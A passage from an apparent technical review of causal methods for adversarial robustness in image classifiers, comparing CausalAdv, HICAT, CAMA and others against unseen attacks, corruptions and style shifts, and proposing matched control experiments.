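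Evaluation details also have to match. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks. By its own estimate, this raised accuracies by about half a point over RobustBench's. That would not matter if every model in a comparison were evaluated the same way, but it could account for much of a one-point lead over a figure copied from the leaderboard.

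**A control with no causal content.** This is the requirement that the causal papers most clearly fail to meet. The control should add the same kind of term, with the same number of parameters and the same computing cost, but without the feature that the causal argument says is important:

| Method | Causal ingredient | Control of the same form |
|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | Style features orthogonal to the content weights | A second head on a random projection of Z |
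| AIR | Agreement between two styles of one image | Pulling attacked views towards natural ones under a single augmentation |
| DHAT | Subtracting the logits of the background | A target softened equally without a mask |
| HICAT | A gate that depends on each image's background | The same gate values, shuffled among images of each class |
| CausalIB | Equal slopes across noise samples | An ordinary penalty on curvature, tuned to the same strength |
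| CausalDiff | Separate content and style vectors | One undivided vector of the same total size |

HICAT's class-wise ablation comes closest to such a control. CausalDiff has one in its toy study but not in its experiments on photographs.

CausalAdv-T is the easiest method to start with, because its code is public and AutoAttack can test the trained network directly. One would train three models five times each: TRADES alone, TRADES with the style head, and TRADES with a head on a random projection. Each would get an equally large search over weight decay and loss weights, and would be tested against AutoAttack and perturbations transferred from the other two. If the random projection did as well as the style head, the gain would come from having a second classifier, not from separating content from style.

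## Unseen attacks, corruptions and changes of style

Most of the results so far come from testing a network against the kind of perturbation it was trained on. Causal objectives should do best when tested on changes that nobody thought of during training. If a network predicts from content alone, fog, a colour shift or a new background should not change its prediction.

Adversarial training offers no such assurance, because it lowers the loss only within one set of perturbations, and the set available to another attack may only partly overlap with it. On CIFAR-10, for example, training that lets every pixel value change by up to 8/255 covers perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. An attack limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5 can't make a change that large, but it can change a single pixel value by 0.5, about sixteen times the limit used in training.

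### How far adversarial training transfers

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust models in two ways. The first kept the type of attack used in training but changed the images. For CIFAR-10, it used four alternative test sets and 15 corruptions, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The second kept the original images but used six unfamiliar attacks. One had a larger perturbation limit (12/255), one had a Euclidean limit, one shifted pixels, one changed colours, and two limited the estimated visible difference.

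For models trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points in both tests. The drop was 30 points for fog, 32 for changes in contrast, and 38 for a test set of artistic renditions. These are changes of style, so a method that ignores style could improve a lot on adversarial training.

| Model | Robust accuracy, original test | Shifted images | Unseen attacks |
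|---|---|---|---|
| Generated training images, WRN-70-16 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 |
| AWP with extra photographs, WRN-28-10 | 60.1 | 38.2 | 31.3 |
| Hypersphere embedding, WRN-34-20 | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 |
| PGD training with early stopping, WRN-34-20 | 53.5 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 52.6 | 31.6 | 26.5 |

Li and colleagues point out that the most robust models lose the most points under these shifts, and describe this as diminishing returns. The relative loss is similar, though, since all five models in the table keep between 60% and 64% of their robust accuracy on shifted images. For many shifts, plotting robustness on shifted images against robustness on the original images gives a nearly straight line across the full set of models. Causal methods can aim for results above this line, where a network that ignores style should lie.

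Robustness to unseen attacks is harder to predict. Hypersphere embedding, the normalization method that came close to CausalAdv-T under AutoAttack, ranks 70th on the original test but third when unseen attacks and shifted images are included. It is 20 points more robust than TRADES to unseen attacks, though it isn't based on a causal argument. Gradient masking could explain part of this lead, because the method changes the scale of the logits and the unseen attacks are individual gradient-based attacks, not an ensemble like AutoAttack.

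Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019, later expanded), built a benchmark from larger, visible changes. Each attack is a function A that alters the image according to some hidden settings δ:

$$x' = A(x,\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

PGD then searches over δ instead of the pixels. In the snow attack, δ sets the brightness of individual snowflakes, and in the elastic attack it sets how the image is warped. The benchmark's score is the average accuracy over eight such attacks.

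On ImageNet, a normally trained ResNet-50 scored 1.6%. Adversarial training with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value raised this to 10.0%, and training with a Euclidean limit of 5 raised it to 13.9%, with slightly higher clean accuracy. Adversarial training therefore improves robustness to visible changes, but only modestly. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a much larger network trained on more images and without attacks, scored 19.2%, even though PGD with a budget of 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. Resistance to pixel noise therefore does not reliably predict resistance to changes of style.

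An earlier version of the paper, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), found that training harder against one attack can make a network less robust to others. Its score for an attack A compares a model's accuracy with the best accuracy that adversarial training against A itself achieves, over six strengths of the attack:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{best}}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

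On 100 ImageNet classes, raising the training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 increased a ResNet-50's score on the attack used in training from 72.1 to 88.1. Its average score on six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8.

### Learning how a manipulation changes an image

CAMA, the deep causal manipulation augmented model, was designed for changes that are absent from training. In their 2020 NeurIPS paper, Cheng Zhang, Kun Zhang and Yingzhen Li divide the causes that don't determine the label into two groups. Intrinsic style S, such as a person's handwriting, is out of an attacker's reach. Manipulations M, such as moving or rotating a digit, are not. The label takes the place of content, so the graph is

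Y → X ← S, with M → X

A valid attack is an intervention on the manipulation variable M that doesn't change the digit or the handwriting. It also doesn't change how the digit and handwriting affect the image, so a model that has learned this relationship only needs to infer the effect of the manipulation.

CAMA learns to generate images from their causes:

$$p(x,y,s,m) = p(y)\,p(s)\,p(m)\,p(x\,|\,y,s,m)$$

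An encoder estimates the manipulation from the image, q(m|x), and then the style from the image, label and manipulation, q(s|x,y,m). For clean images, training fixes M at zero and maximizes a lower bound on the log-probability of the image and label:

$$B_0(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{q(s|x,y,m=0)}\left[\log\frac{p(x\,|\,y,s,m=0)\,p(y)\,p(s)}{q(s\,|\,x,y,m=0)}\right]$$

The bound rises when S helps to redraw the image, and falls when the estimated S strays from its prior distribution p(s). If manipulated images are also available, training maximizes

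$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\,B_0(x,y) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{manipulated}}\,B(x,y)$$

where B is a similar bound that infers M instead of fixing it. This requires knowing which images someone has manipulated, but not how.

To classify an image, CAMA estimates how probable the image would be under each label and applies Bayes' rule. It can also adapt to unlabelled test images by maximizing

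$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\,B(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\log\sum_c \exp B(x,c)$$

The second term sums over all labels c because the true label is unknown. Adaptation updates only the parts of the network that handle M, so what the model has learned about digits and handwriting stays fixed.

Suppose a model trained only on centred digits is given a "1" shifted sideways. It estimates a log-probability of −100 for the image as a "1" and −98 as a "7". If these are the only two labels considered, it gives "1" a probability of 0.12. If adapting the model to shifts changes the estimates to −80 and −83, the probability of "1" rises to 0.95.

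On shifted MNIST digits, CAMA trained on clean images was only slightly more accurate than an ordinary network before adaptation. After adapting to the same kind of shift, it was clearly more accurate, and 1% of the shifted test images was enough for adaptation. VIB, which has no causal graph, came close to CAMA on vertical shifts, so most of CAMA's advantage there seems to come from adaptation.

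Zhang, Zhang and Li also found that training an ordinary network on shifts in one direction could make it worse at handling shifts in the other. CAMA avoided this problem, but adapting it to vertical shifts did not change its accuracy on horizontal shifts, so it had not learned anything about shifts in general.

CAMA was also more robust than an ordinary network to FGSM and PGD on MNIST, and adaptation added another 20 to 40 points. The test on photographs used only the airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, because generative classifiers of this kind stay below 50% clean accuracy on all ten classes. CAMA's clean accuracy on these two classes was 88.85%, compared with 95.60% for a larger ordinary network. Adaptation added 5 to 8 points under attack, but did not help against PGD with a budget of 0.2.

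The gains from adaptation under attack are not good evidence of robustness. The attacks seem to have targeted the model before it adapted, and the model then adapted using all the attacked test images. A real attacker could attack the adapted model. PGD also falls outside Zhang, Zhang and Li's definition of a valid attack, because its perturbation depends on the label and the network's weights. They list such attacks as future work. None of their comparisons includes an adversarially trained network.

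The best evidence that the causal structure helps comes from synthetic measurements generated from a known graph. CAMA models these measurements as effects of the label and of other observed causes. Shifting those other causes greatly reduced an ordinary network's accuracy but had little effect on CAMA's. CAMA became much less robust when its graph had several variables in the wrong places. The right graph can therefore help a great deal, but it isn't known for photographs.

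### Causal methods outside their training attack

The other causal methods have only scattered results of this kind:

- **CausalAdv:** Ness and colleagues tested it against attacks with Euclidean limits, but without a matched baseline.
- **AIR:** The penalty raised accuracy on the most severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images by about one point.
- **CausalIB:** Every attack is new to this method because it trains on none, but its main results cover only small pixel perturbations.
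- **CausalDiff:** It also trains on no attacks, and its tests include shifted pixels and simulated fog.
- **HICAT:** It stayed ahead of MART, UIAT and DHAT at budgets up to 24/255, three times the training budget, though with the same norm.

Luo and colleagues also compared HICAT and DHAT on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and snow. They generated adversarial examples from these images with a budget of 4/255 and tested networks trained on ordinary ImageNet. Under AutoAttack, DHAT scored 30.43% and HICAT 30.85%. The researchers attribute HICAT's result to its bias estimator, which they say treats corruptions such as snow as irrelevant background. But HICAT uses the estimator only during training, on uncorrupted photographs, so it can't act on the snow in a test image.

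The score combines the effects of the corruption and the attack. Luo and colleagues give no accuracy on corrupted images without an attack, so the test does not show whether HICAT handles corruption better. It is also unclear whether they attacked each network directly or transferred the examples from another network. One way to separate the two effects is to compare the scores with those on ordinary ImageNet at the same budget. SGLR, included below, is an adversarial training method that softens the training labels.

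| Method | AutoAttack, ImageNet | AutoAttack, ImageNet-C | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 38.94 | 28.36 | 72.8% |
| SGLR | 39.47 | 30.06 | 76.2% |
| UIAT | 40.18 | 29.74 | 74.0% |
| DHAT | 41.70 | 30.43 | 73.0% |
| HICAT | 42.85 | 30.85 | 72.0% |

HICAT has the highest score on both sets but keeps the smallest share of its robustness. Its lead over DHAT shrinks from 1.15 points to 0.42. If causal alignment made the network less sensitive to style, its lead should have stayed the same or grown. The shares are only a rough guide, because the two columns may come from different kinds of attack. With 50,000 test images, sampling error alone could change the difference between two methods by about 0.3 points.

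HICAT's experiments include no attacks that use another norm, move pixels or change colours, and DHAT's results in that comparison have the same gap. The main experiments for CausalAdv and CausalIB also include no accuracy results on corrupted images, although testing on such images would match their causal argument most directly.

Corruption tests and attack tests also measure different things. Kaufmann and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-C correlates with accuracy under random versions of their attacks. When the attacks search for the worst settings, the results look more like those for pixel perturbations. AIR's small gain on corrupted images is therefore weak evidence that it would resist attacks that choose the most harmful style.

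### Other ways to resist unseen changes

Training on several perturbation types is the most direct alternative to a causal objective. Kang and colleagues attacked each training image twice, once with a limit per pixel value and once with a Euclidean limit, and updated the network on whichever image gave the higher loss:

$$\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_1}L(\theta,x+\delta,y),\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon_2}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big)\Big]$$

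Adding a second training attack doubled the computation needed for training but raised the best average score on unseen attacks only from 50.7, with the Euclidean attack alone, to 50.9. The best network trained only with a limit on the change to each pixel value scored 42.3, so choosing a better training attack mattered far more than adding a second one.

A more elaborate method, which learns the noise to use for several norms, scored 51.1% on the CIFAR-10 version of the later benchmark. Kaufmann and colleagues report this as a rise from 21.4% for the best single-norm baseline, but elsewhere they list single-norm networks with the same architecture at 41.5% and 45.8%. The gain over the better of these is 5.3 points, rather than 29.7.

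Stronger augmentation works well when combined with adversarial training. PixMix, which mixes training images with other pictures, scored only 15.0% on its own. Adding it to TRADES with a budget of 8/255 raised the score from 41.4% to 47.4% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. With a budget of 4/255, it added 7.8 points to the score and 2.1 to clean accuracy.

Directly changing the style of training images did little without adversarial training. Stylized ImageNet repaints photographs in different artistic styles to make networks rely less on texture. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, it raised a ResNet-50's average score on unseen attacks from 13.2 to 14.6, while AugMix, which blends randomly augmented copies of an image, raised it to 23.2. The small gain from Stylized ImageNet suggests that reliance on texture is not the main weakness.

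Penalizing changes in features can also help without a causal graph. Perceptual adversarial training limits the attack by an estimate of how different the original and attacked images look to a person. On 100 ImageNet classes, it scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best single-norm network. Adding variation regularization, a penalty on how much the later features vary, raised its score to 29.5%. Li and colleagues also list variation regularization among the few methods that could exceed their linear trend on unseen attacks or shifted images. They found that extra data, augmentation and larger models gave limited or no benefit beyond that trend.

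The nearest comparison of an invariance objective with existing defences against several attacks comes from Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*. They treat each type of attack as a separate environment and use risk extrapolation, which in its common form minimizes

$$\sum_{e=1}^{n} R_e + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\ldots,R_n)$$

Here R_e is the average loss under attack e. The variance term penalizes a network for doing well against one attack and badly against another. Worst-case robustness to the attacks used in training was similar to or better than that of existing methods. Like the causal methods, this approach is meant to keep predictions reliable when conditions change, but it needs no estimate of style.

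None of these experiments compares a content–style objective with training on several perturbation types using equal compute. Luo and colleagues report training times, but only alongside methods that train on a single perturbation type. On a WRN-28-10, one epoch takes 0.161 GPU-hours with TRADES, 0.176 with HICAT and 0.192 with AWP. A fair comparison could give TRADES about 9% more epochs than HICAT, and choose one of two attack types at random for each batch to avoid running both. Adding PixMix to both methods would then show whether the causal terms still help when the training images are already more varied.
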